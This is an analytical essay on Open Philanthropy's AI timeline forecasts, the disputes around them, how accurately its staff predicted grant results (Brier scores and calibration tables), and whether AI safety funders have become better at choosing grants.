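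Alexander still considers the report mostly a success, since fixing one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that looks prescient today. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, arguing that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI would need and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he built on her model, adjusting the inputs to match his own views, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that can give either 2030 or 2050, and suspected that people choose a date and then look for inputs that fit. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his mind about the date.

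All these verdicts depend on other forecasts, because transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived. In December 2025, Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought 2050 was still a reasonable median for a tenfold acceleration in growth, though his own was about 2045. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. She clearly underestimated the growth in effective computing power, but her date could still turn out to be roughly right if the economy is slow to absorb capable AI.

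### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky took Cotra's report as typical of Open Philanthropy's views on timing. He cited a report by Joe Carlsmith for its views on the danger, which put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of several steps, and Yudkowsky accused him of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", which means splitting an event into many steps and giving each too low a probability. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%, while six at 90% multiply to 53%. Multiplying is correct if the individual probabilities are, so the objection holds only if Carlsmith's were too low.

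Yudkowsky said the funder's staff had told him in person that views like these would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, anyone who expected AI within 30 years or put the risk above 10% had controlled substantial funding or had the funder's reputation behind their views. He would not count tolerance of dissent inside the organisation, or public statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He thought those statements had done harm, because they came from a respected organisation and made an emergency sound like a remote possibility.

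### Did these beliefs guide the grants?

One person who replied had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI when Open Philanthropy was funding it. He agreed that Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 came to roughly a 30-year median and a 10% risk. But he thought this had made little difference to grants for technical research, because almost everyone prefers to work on scenarios where AI arrives early and is dangerous, since they have more influence there. He also remembered someone at Open Philanthropy declining to tell him their view on a question because they did not want grantees to adapt to the funder's opinions. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's recollection, though staff may have treated the two organisations differently.

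Buck Shlegeris went further, saying he believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work that assumed AI would arrive sooner and pose more risk than Yudkowsky described, and that many staff held such views. When Carlsmith's low estimate came out, Shlegeris thought it was "silly". Karnofsky wrote that he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, he said publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

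Most of this evidence is what insiders and friends recalled years later. The best evidence comes from documents written at the time. Karnofsky's 2016 post made the priority of AI depend on the chance that it would arrive early, and the published case for the OpenAI grant explicitly addressed what would matter if transformative AI came within 20 years. Those documents refute the claim that a 30-year median dictated the grants.

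The median could still have affected how funders divided their money. Suppose that a dollar spent in 2020 does five times as much good if AI arrives within 20 years as it does if AI arrives later. For a funder who gives early arrival a 15% chance, 47% of the expected benefit comes from early scenarios. For one who gives it a 50% chance, 83% does. Both should take early scenarios seriously, but they should spend their money differently. The multiple of five is also open to dispute. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?*, a rough research note, argues that the usual case for concentrating on early arrival overlooks major considerations on the other side.

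Yudkowsky also blamed effective altruists in Oxford, but there the evidence is clearly against him. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran an exercise in which well-known staff there drew their probabilities of AGI arriving by each date. The eight median years were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so five of the eight expected AGI by 2034. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky named as an example of the Oxford view, said that he had been wrong about timelines but that he did not speak for the others. He also thought that people close to Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

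The charge about publicity is harder to answer. Someone who attended a private talk in 2018 recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that saying so openly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. The worry was defensible, but the secrecy meant that outsiders saw only the longer forecasts. Davidson's report, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043, came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on it said the basic model had existed since December 2021 and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT appeared. So Open Philanthropy did not wait for public opinion to change, but its slow review process delayed the report until after the period Yudkowsky was asking about.

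### Who forecast better?

Karnofsky accepted that his timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the later change was, but said he knew of very few people who had published comparably specific forecasts that now look better. He credited Kokotajlo with being closer to the truth in one exchange.

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, did much worse than Cotra on at least one important question, and Open Philanthropy's forecasts were unusually bold by comparison. In 2020 Cotra predicted that companies would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

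Yudkowsky suspected that such forecasters had told the funder what it wanted to hear. As an example, he said they had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did that July. A commenter who checked the tournament's report found that the superforecasters had given it at least 5%. The commenter also pointed out that forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress, because Open Philanthropy itself expected it. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, although it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research two months after the tournament ended. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should think it somewhat more likely that the forecasters had been honest but bad at predicting AI.

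Yudkowsky's own record is hard to score. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have a "fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which one commenter read as a median forecast of about 2028. Both statements were partly jokes, and neither date has passed. The commenter estimated that Yudkowsky's implied date would prove more accurate than Cotra's if AI able to kill everyone and run the economy arrived before 2037, and gave that a 55% chance. Yudkowsky replied that he had mainly told Cotra that nobody knew the date, and that saying "I don't know" is better than giving wrong numbers.

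*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* presents an openly selective list of Yudkowsky's earlier mistakes, so it cannot show how often he was right. Before ChatGPT, he argued that Cotra's date was too late, and current forecasts suggest he was right. But he did not predict the cause. He had expected researchers to look for a new approach if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s, but the existing one improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

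### The contest for essays that might change the funder's mind

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 and gave six prizes worth $225,000 in total. According to its announcement of the winners, Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a report on the 2022 tournament, and called the report the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

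The winners mostly argued that the danger was smaller or further away than the funder thought. One argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI soon. Some readers thought this essay was weak because, in their view, investors had obviously not been thinking about AGI. Another reader was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be losing its sense of urgency just when it was most needed.

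A staff member replied that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He said the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical than the funder, because the contest was looking for the best challenges to those views. But an essay could also have challenged the judges by arguing that their estimates for AGI by 2043, which ranged from about 10% to 45%, were too low. Hobbhahn's critique of Cotra argued for shorter timelines and was right about efficiency, but it was not among the winners.

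Yudkowsky cited the contest as evidence that the funder rewarded disagreement only when it pointed towards longer timelines and lower risk. The results fit his description, and the largest single prize even went to a tournament whose forecasts of training costs were much worse than Cotra's. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy would not have run the contest if FTX had not started a similar one and then collapsed, and that it had not seemed excited by the entries. The announcement warned that other judges might have chosen differently and that the judges did not endorse every conclusion. The contest is therefore some evidence of which critics the funder honoured in public, but very little evidence about its grants, because the largest disputed ones were made years earlier.

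### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts still differ by decades. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

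In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is a different milestone, but it would almost certainly meet the panel's test too, so the panel does disagree with those who forecast that milestone.

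The panel answered in April and May, before the AI Futures Project had the evidence behind its latest update. The superforecasters' poor record on training costs is another reason to give their dates less weight. But the AI Futures Project is extrapolating from an estimate for a single company, and its researchers have just changed their own forecasts a great deal. Cotra's median was more than 20 years too late if the AI Futures Project is right, but close if the panel is right.

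### Which grants would have been different?

Shorter timelines would probably have strengthened the case for the OpenAI grant. They would have weakened the scientific case for the early MIRI grants, because the funder's advisers had the strongest doubts about MIRI's research in the scenario where deep learning succeeded soon. Yudkowsky may still be right that a funder that shared his view of the danger would have given MIRI more money, but shorter timelines alone would not have led to that.

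Karnofsky thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and some wanted Open Philanthropy to fund almost anything that could plausibly use the money. The history of CSET supports him on policy work, which did not turn out to be too slow. People from CSET had senior government jobs about two years after it opened.

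Spending much more on technical research would also have been difficult. Peter Favaloro, who made such grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of qualified grantmakers had limited them, and that his team had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. But a funder that expected transformative AI within ten years would have had a stronger reason to recruit grantmakers early and help create more such projects.

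The biggest difference might have been in public communication. Open Philanthropy could have publicised its staff's shorter estimates before ChatGPT, or paid other people to warn the public and politicians. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI did not remember many such projects that were ready for funding in 2020. Yudkowsky thought that nothing before ChatGPT had persuaded many people to take the danger seriously, which makes it doubtful that an earlier campaign would have succeeded.

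## How accurately Open Philanthropy predicted its grants' results

Besides forecasting AI, Open Philanthropy's staff made thousands of smaller predictions about what their grantees would do, starting in early 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the aim was to state the predictions already implicit in grant decisions so that staff could later check how accurate they had been.

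One of Open Philanthropy's first predictions accompanied a $500,000 grant in March 2016 to Philip Tetlock, a professor who studies forecasting. He planned to turn pundits' vague claims into numerical predictions, and *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* gave a 50% chance that the project would convert at least five more claims by the end of the year. That August, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *UC Berkeley Center for Human Compatible AI 2016* gave a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

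Staff predicted a grant's results in an optional section of the internal paper that recommended it. Each prediction had a claim, a probability and a date. The grant's investigator later marked the claim true or false, usually when the grant came up for renewal. Muehlhauser, who promoted the practice, argued that numbers prevent misunderstandings, since "likely" can mean 55% to one colleague and 90% to another. But in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) admitted that the organisation was so far encouraging predictions without doing much to ensure that anyone could score them.

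### Scoring the predictions for one grant

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the predictions. Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Open Philanthropy (2017) published five predictions about a $1,125,000 grant to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, along with the result of the fundraising. The other results are in 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

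| Prediction | Probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises $750,000 from other donors by February 2017 | 70% | True (about $1 million) | 0.09 |
| Raises $1,250,000 from other donors by February 2017 | 35% | False | 0.12 |
| Hires at least two staff in 2017 | 60% | True (three) | 0.16 |
| Claims at least 1,500 career changes in 2017 | 66% | False (1,205) | 0.44 |
| Claims at least 2,400 career changes in 2017 | 33% | False (1,205) | 0.11 |

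The average Brier score is 0.18, which is better than guessing 50% every time. But 80,000 Hours weights career changes by importance, and during 2017 it gave its biggest successes much more weight. With the new weights, its total was roughly 2,400. The prediction that it would reach 1,500 then comes true, but the total is too close to 2,400 to tell whether the prediction that it would reach 2,400 does too. The average Brier score falls to 0.12 if 80,000 Hours just missed 2,400 and rises to 0.19 if it just reached it. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant, its public explanation did not mention how staff had scored these predictions.

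### How often the predictions came true

Javier Prieto, who worked at Open Philanthropy, analysed all of its staff's predictions about grants in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022). By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, about one for every $1 million granted, and 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 382 of those true and 361 false, and had not yet assessed another 487. They left the remaining 115 unjudged, for example because the wording was too vague, checking would have taken too long, or the prediction depended on a condition that was never met.

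Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Prieto grouped the 743 scored predictions into ten bands. Each band includes its upper limit, so a prediction of exactly 90% belongs to the 80–90% band.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
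| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Across most of the probability range, staff's predictions came true about as often as they expected. The clear exception was the top band, where only five of eight near-certain predictions came true. If all eight had been 95% predictions, a well-calibrated forecaster would see three or more fail less than 1% of the time, so staff were probably overconfident when they felt almost sure. Eight predictions are too few to show how overconfident they were, and Prieto's method gives a range of about 34% to 83% for the true success rate.

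Open Philanthropy also posted the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader argued that the overconfidence was more widespread. Events that staff thought very unlikely happened slightly more often than predicted, and events in several of the higher-probability bands happened slightly less often. Prieto tested this by fitting a straight line to the ten bands. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1, and overconfidence gives a lower slope. His 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1, which suggests mild overconfidence overall.

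Overconfident predictions are not necessarily optimistic, and the table gives little sign that staff generally thought too well of their grantees. Only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening, so the low-probability bands mostly contain good results that staff thought unlikely. Grantees achieved these results slightly more often than staff expected.

### Why the overall score was still modest

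The average Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 that staff could have earned by writing 50% every time. In slides for a workshop that June, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Uncertainty depends only on how often the predicted events happen. If a share *b* of them happen, it equals *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 when *b* is one half. Miscalibration, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was close to zero here. Resolution measures how well forecasters separate the events that will happen from those that won't. Its maximum here was 0.25, and staff achieved about 15% of that.

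Resolution matters a great deal to a grantmaker. If half of all grantees reach their targets, a forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help the grantmaker choose between grantees.

Prieto thought staff would need to spend much more time on their forecasts to improve resolution, because they made most of them in seconds or minutes. Muehlhauser said people can become well calibrated just by learning the limits of their own knowledge through reflection and training, while good resolution requires research into the particular grantee. A forum reader suggested that staff might also have picked the questions they were most unsure about. That is plausible, since a third of the scored predictions were between 40% and 60%.

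For comparison, untrained first-year participants in Tetlock's forecasting tournament scored 0.21, and forecasters on Metaculus averaged 0.15. Prieto warned against reading much into the comparison. Those forecasters answered different questions and could update their answers as news came in, while Open Philanthropy's staff predicted each outcome only once.

These figures cover all of Open Philanthropy's work, including farm animal welfare and global health. Prieto reported that three quarters of the focus areas scored better than 0.25 but did not say which ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff predicted the results of AI safety grants more or less accurately than those of other grants.

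### Longer horizons did not hurt accuracy

About half of the predictions were made no more than two years ahead, and only 13% were made four or more years ahead. Prieto found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy, although one would expect longer forecasts to be worse.

The most likely explanation for the five-year forecasts being as accurate as the one-year forecasts is that staff chose their own questions and picked easier ones for the longer period. For example, a grantmaker considering a new research centre might forecast whether it will still exist in five years, but not whether it will publish an influential paper by then, because that seems too hard to predict. Much more is already known about the coming year, so even a fairly difficult question about it might seem worth answering.

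Other forecasting projects fit this explanation. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew in Tetlock's tournament, where the organisers set the questions, but scores tend to improve with longer horizons on the site PredictionBook, where users pick their own. Prieto also pointed out that a distant deadline doesn't always mean a complicated forecast. A study that takes five years because of a delay may involve no more steps than one that takes two. So his result gives no reason to trust Open Philanthropy's forecasts about the distant future in general.

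### Staff marked their own work

Prieto's main caveat was that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, because grant investigators are normally the ones in touch with the grantee and learn the outcome first. They might choose easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous ones, perhaps without noticing. Scoring choices can change the result. For example, the score for the 80,000 Hours predictions is 0.18 with the old weights for career changes and either 0.12 or 0.19 with the new ones.

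The scored predictions were also not a representative sample. Staff often left predictions unscored while a grant was still active and might be renewed, and those grants may differ from the ones that had ended. If the 487 overdue predictions had an average Brier score of 0.30, the combined average would be roughly no better than chance. Staff did much better than that on the predictions they scored, so they probably did beat chance overall, but perhaps by less than the published figure suggests.

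Prieto added that he formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data, and he called the results "narrative speculations". He was also "very scared of Goodhart's Law", the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to score well on it.

Outsiders could write and score the predictions instead, and by 2022 Open Philanthropy was experimenting with having other people suggest questions. Prieto doubted that this would work on a large scale, because much of the information is confidential, investigators have little time to explain a grant to somebody else, and outsiders who pressed grantees for results might damage the relationship. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, has gone further by publishing forecasts on its grant pages, and GiveWell (2024) invited anyone to forecast some of the questions on Metaculus. Publishing forecasts is easier for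 a water chlorination programme than for a confidential AI policy grant, but many AI safety grants are not confidential.

### Hiring researchers and reducing risk

A sample prediction in Prieto's slides gives the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford an 80% chance of hiring at least two postdoctoral researchers by July 2022. If it did, the prediction would earn an excellent score of 0.04. But a grantmaker could predict every hire correctly and still be wrong about whether the hires reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They reduce it only if the researchers find something useful that they would not have found in another job, somebody with the power to act on it does, and the action helps.

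Someone who predicted in 2017 that Karnofsky would still be on OpenAI's board three years later, and that OpenAI would still be a leading laboratory, would have been right about both. Those predictions would not have settled whether the grant to OpenAI did good or harm, which people still disagree about.

The Brier score also weights every prediction equally, so a prediction about a minor hire counts as much as one about the result that justified the grant. One forum reader worried that staff would make predictions about less important matters, where a mistake is less embarrassing. Prieto worried that staff would spend as little time on important predictions as on trivial ones. Some of his colleagues saw little value in making predictions because they had so little to do with decisions. He wondered whether staff should make fewer predictions about single grants and more about broad strategy.

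In defence of the practice, Muehlhauser argued that Open Philanthropy's staff may never learn whether a grant caused a grantee's success, but they can at least learn whether the things they expected happened about as often as they said. This is useful because a grantmaker who is badly wrong about whether a centre will manage to hire people probably shouldn't be trusted on what its research will do for the world, though being right about hiring is a much weaker reason for trust.

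### Why long-range forecasts rarely get a score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser investigated how accurate people have been at forecasting ten or more years ahead. He looked for past studies and commissioned a new one, which collected several hundred old forecasts. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of these studies.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, somebody predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts were precise, but the statistics needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. They also often had little reason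 to be careful, because no one had firm plans to check their forecasts.

Even forecasts with exact figures were hard to score. In notes to the study, Open Philanthropy described a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was fairly close. But the researchers had treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Since the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, they marked the forecast wrong.

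Muehlhauser found Tetlock's earlier research on political experts more useful. The experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer-term forecasts, mostly for three to five years ahead, captured about 13%. Muehlhauser had expected a larger decline. But Tetlock had chosen questions with definite answers, such as whether a party would keep its majority, and very few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published those results.

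Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's questions were imprecise because the factors that matter most to a grant decision are impossible to state precisely, or would take far too much work to. For example, no agreed measurement would settle whether "This centre will make advanced AI safer" was true, and the funder would have decided whether to renew the grant long before anyone could judge.

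A grantmaker can get around vague wording in its predictions by naming a judge in advance and predicting what the judge will say. Open Philanthropy did this when it predicted that an adviser would think well of the Berkeley centre. This method works for a centre's reputation or the quality of its research, but not for the risk of an AI catastrophe, which the judge can't observe any better than the grantmaker can.

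### No published update since 2022

Prieto also reported in his slides that staff did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. This is the only published evidence on whether they got better at forecasting, but it is weak, because he had only about six years of predictions and staff may have attempted harder questions in later years.

By early 2024, Open Philanthropy had a forecasting team that was also responsible for its internal predictions. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) promised that the team would occasionally publish what it learned, and gave Prieto's report as an example. No newer accuracy figures seem to have appeared. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, which paid for outside forecasting projects, but it says its grantmakers still often predict the results of their grants.

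The data to update Prieto's analysis should exist. In March 2022, 1,448 predictions had not yet come due. Few predictions looked more than four years ahead, so most of those dates have now passed. Scoring these predictions could nearly triple Prieto's sample. Publishing the results by focus area would show for the first time how well staff predicted what AI safety grantees would do.

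## Have the funders become better at choosing grants?

Prieto found no sign that Open Philanthropy's staff became more accurate at predicting their grants' results between 2016 and 2022. They could still have become better at choosing grants, because a grantmaker can learn to find stronger projects without getting better at predicting their results. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), thinks experience has helped. He said in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving's staff benefit from "over a decade of learning", both from watching what their grants achieved and from private information about grantees. The post was a recruitment notice, and he did not compare later grants with earlier ones. No funder appears to have published such a comparison.

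### What would count as learning

A rise in the share of grants that succeed would not be enough to show that funders choose better, because the field has improved too. In 2015 a funder of AI safety had few experienced applicants to choose from. By 2026 there were established research groups, and training programmes were producing new researchers every year. Suppose that in 2016, 10% of applicants had excellent projects and a funder gave them 20% of its grants, and that by 2025 excellent projects made up 30% of applications and received 40% of the grants. The share of grants going to excellent projects would have doubled, but in both years it would have been ten percentage points higher than if the funder had chosen at random.

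One way to test whether a funder has become better at choosing grants is to track what happened to the applicants it rejected as well as those it funded. Money helps people succeed, so funded applicants should do better than rejected ones even if the funder chose at random. But if money helps about as much as it used to, a growing gap between the two groups would be a sign that the funder is choosing better.

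The reason a grant succeeded also matters. If grantmakers write down their reasons for funding it before they know the result, they can later check whether it worked in the way they expected. The record also guards against hindsight bias.

An outside reviewer could also score old and new proposals side by side, without knowing which ones the funder chose or how they turned out. That would limit outcome bias, though not perfectly. The reviewer could tell that a proposal was recent if it mentioned ChatGPT, and anyone who knows the field would recognise the early plans of a group that is now famous.

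### How many grants a comparison needs

Suppose a funder's large successes rise from 5% of its grants to 10%, which would be a spectacular improvement under hits-based giving. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, an evaluator needs about 435 grants from each period. Other changes need quite different numbers:

| Change | Grants needed in each period |
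|---|---|
| Large successes rise from 5% to 10% | 435 |
| The same rise, but any grantee also has a 10% chance of prospering for unrelated reasons | 1,080 |
| Ordinary successes rise from 40% to 55% | 173 |

Muehlhauser counts hundreds of AI grants since 2015. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the technical safety team alone made more than 200 in 2025. At that pace there will soon be enough recent grants for a comparison, but the number of early grants is fixed. With only 100 grants from each period, an evaluator would detect a real doubling of the success rate about a quarter of the time. It will also be several more years before anyone can recognise the large successes among the recent grants.

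The calculation assumes that grants succeed or fail independently. Grants for the same line of research tend to succeed or fail together, so the true requirement is higher. An evaluator who looked for a higher hit rate and didn't find one would therefore learn very little. For now, evidence about how funders make their decisions is more useful.

### Did the preparation improve?

Outsiders can compare how Open Philanthropy explained its best-known AI grants when it made them:

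| Year | Grant | What Open Philanthropy published |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI, $500,000 | Expert reviews of the research and its own doubts |
| 2017 | OpenAI, $30 million | An outline of its reasons, without a section on possible harm |
| 2019 | CSET, $55 million | Its reasons and a list of ways the grant could fail or do harm |
| 2020 | MIRI, $7.7 million | A short note that the pros and cons were much as before |

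The improvement between the OpenAI and CSET grants could be a sign of learning, but the most thorough review came first, for a grant one sixtieth the size of OpenAI's, and the thinnest explanation came last. Different people investigated these grants, so one investigator's lessons may never have reached the others. Staff may also have had better reasons than they published.

### Cotra's account from the inside

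Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast of transformative AI, described her experience of making technical grants at Open Philanthropy in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025. She joined in 2016 but made no grants until late 2022, when the collapse of FTX left hundreds of people without money that its foundation had promised them. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding, and Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks.

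She said that most technical grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 had relied on rules of thumb about people, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She considered this reasonable but unsatisfying. She wanted to be able to explain which problem a line of research addressed, why it might work, and what success would achieve. If someone pointed out, for example, that four years of interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) had produced little, she wanted a better answer than that it was wise to support a range of things.

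Her description covers a period when she was mostly doing research herself, and it doesn't fit every grant. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's papers in great detail. But her description does fit the bet on Jason Matheny at CSET and Habryka's support for Alex Turner through the Long-Term Future Fund.

By the time Cotra considered leading the technical portfolio in 2023, everyone who had worked on it had left, some for the FTX Foundation. The people who had chosen the early grants were therefore no longer there to apply anything they might have learned from the results. Karnofsky, her manager, who had been running the AI team, left at about the same time.

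Cotra also explained why colleagues might prefer the quicker method. Forming a detailed opinion of a research area takes months, and little money goes out in the meantime. At the end, the grantmaker will probably still be unsure and want to spread the money over several approaches, which they could have done at the start by following advisers. She answered that studying the area changes the details of a grant, because once she understood a subject, she could work with researchers to find the most useful version of their idea.

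She eventually combined the two methods. For renewals and for applicants who already knew the organisation, she mostly relied on the old rules of thumb. She put her own effort into a narrow call for benchmarks (standard tests) of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The call described a good benchmark, with better and worse examples, and urged applicants to make their tasks harder and more realistic. It led to $25 million in grants. A broader companion call, for evidence of AI's effects on the world, led to another $2 million to $3 million.

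Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. This suggests Cotra had identified a real need, but it doesn't show that her method was better than the old one, because nobody knows what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. She acknowledged that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much work, across ten areas, with far less effort per grant.

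She was pretty happy with the benchmark grants and still believed in much of her argument, but said the wider attempt was "not a wild success". She had written a long memo arguing for the new approach and hoped the organisation's leaders would debate it with her. Without Karnofsky, they had less time and knew less about AI, so they said they were somewhat sceptical but let her try it. She also found it hard to hire people for a plan that was still vague, and suspected she might have finished the benchmark grants faster alone.

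Cotra took four months off from September 2024, about a year after taking over the portfolio. She then spent much of 2025 helping the organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, work on questions including what its past grants had achieved. The funder may therefore have its own assessment of the early grants, but it has not published one. Cotra has since moved to METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do.

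### Lessons in the annual letters

Berger's 2025 letter contains the most direct admission of error about technical grants. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and he thought it had been expanding too slowly. He attributed this mainly to difficulty hiring qualified senior people, including a failed search for someone to run the programme, and to disappointment with the returns on past technical grants. On the second point, he thought the organisation had been too slow to notice that progress in AI was making new research more valuable.

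That disappointment is the closest thing to a published verdict on the early technical grants as a group, though he gave no figures and named no grants. If Berger is right, Open Philanthropy also learned the wrong lesson from its own results and made a worse decision because of it. Early researchers had only weak AI systems to study, so the poor returns from their work were a bad guide to what researchers could do with the much more capable models of 2023.

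The organisation then increased its technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, helped by a detailed call for proposals and a faster approval process. This corrected the slow spending, but it doesn't show whether the new grants were better chosen, and a faster process leaves less time to examine each one. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, commented under Muehlhauser's post that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. That may be sensible when money is plentiful and delay is harmful, but grantmakers then have to rely more on their judgment, which makes past experience more important.

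In the 2026 letter, Berger wrote that many of the most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". His main example was MATS, which grew out of a student side project that Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time. Berger disclosed that his wife works there.

If the best grants looked ordinary at the start, the funder can't claim to have foreseen their success. It made many small grants and gave more to the projects that grew. Noticing early that a project is going well is also a useful skill, and grantmakers can practise it more easily than long-range prediction because they see a grantee's progress at each renewal. They can still misjudge that progress, as the last and largest MIRI renewal suggests.

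The letters also show how quickly the staff has changed. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the team had more than doubled in two years, to about 110 people. A year later it had nearly 150, so more than 60% had joined within about three years. Some of the longest-serving staff who worked on AI strategy left in 2025, including Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson. Coefficient Giving was considering whether to rebuild an AI research team because it needed people who could turn outside research into plans for grants.

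An organisation can keep what its former staff learned if they wrote it down and their successors read it. Open Philanthropy has recorded its reasons for grants since the beginning, which puts it in a better position than most funders. But a new grantmaker who reads a file from 2018 may find the arguments for a grant but not its results, because staff had not scored many of their predictions by 2022.

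### Do the grantmakers have the right experience?

Green-Lowe, whose advocacy group the main funders had turned down, argued in 2025 that AI safety grantmakers lacked training and feedback. He checked the public profiles of staff at the five largest institutional funders and found nobody working on AI safety grants who had previously been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He asked readers to tell him about anyone he had missed.

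He thought inexperience would matter less if grantmakers could learn on the job. Someone who funds malaria prevention can see whether malaria declines and copy the colleagues whose grants work best, but funders of AI policy get no such feedback.

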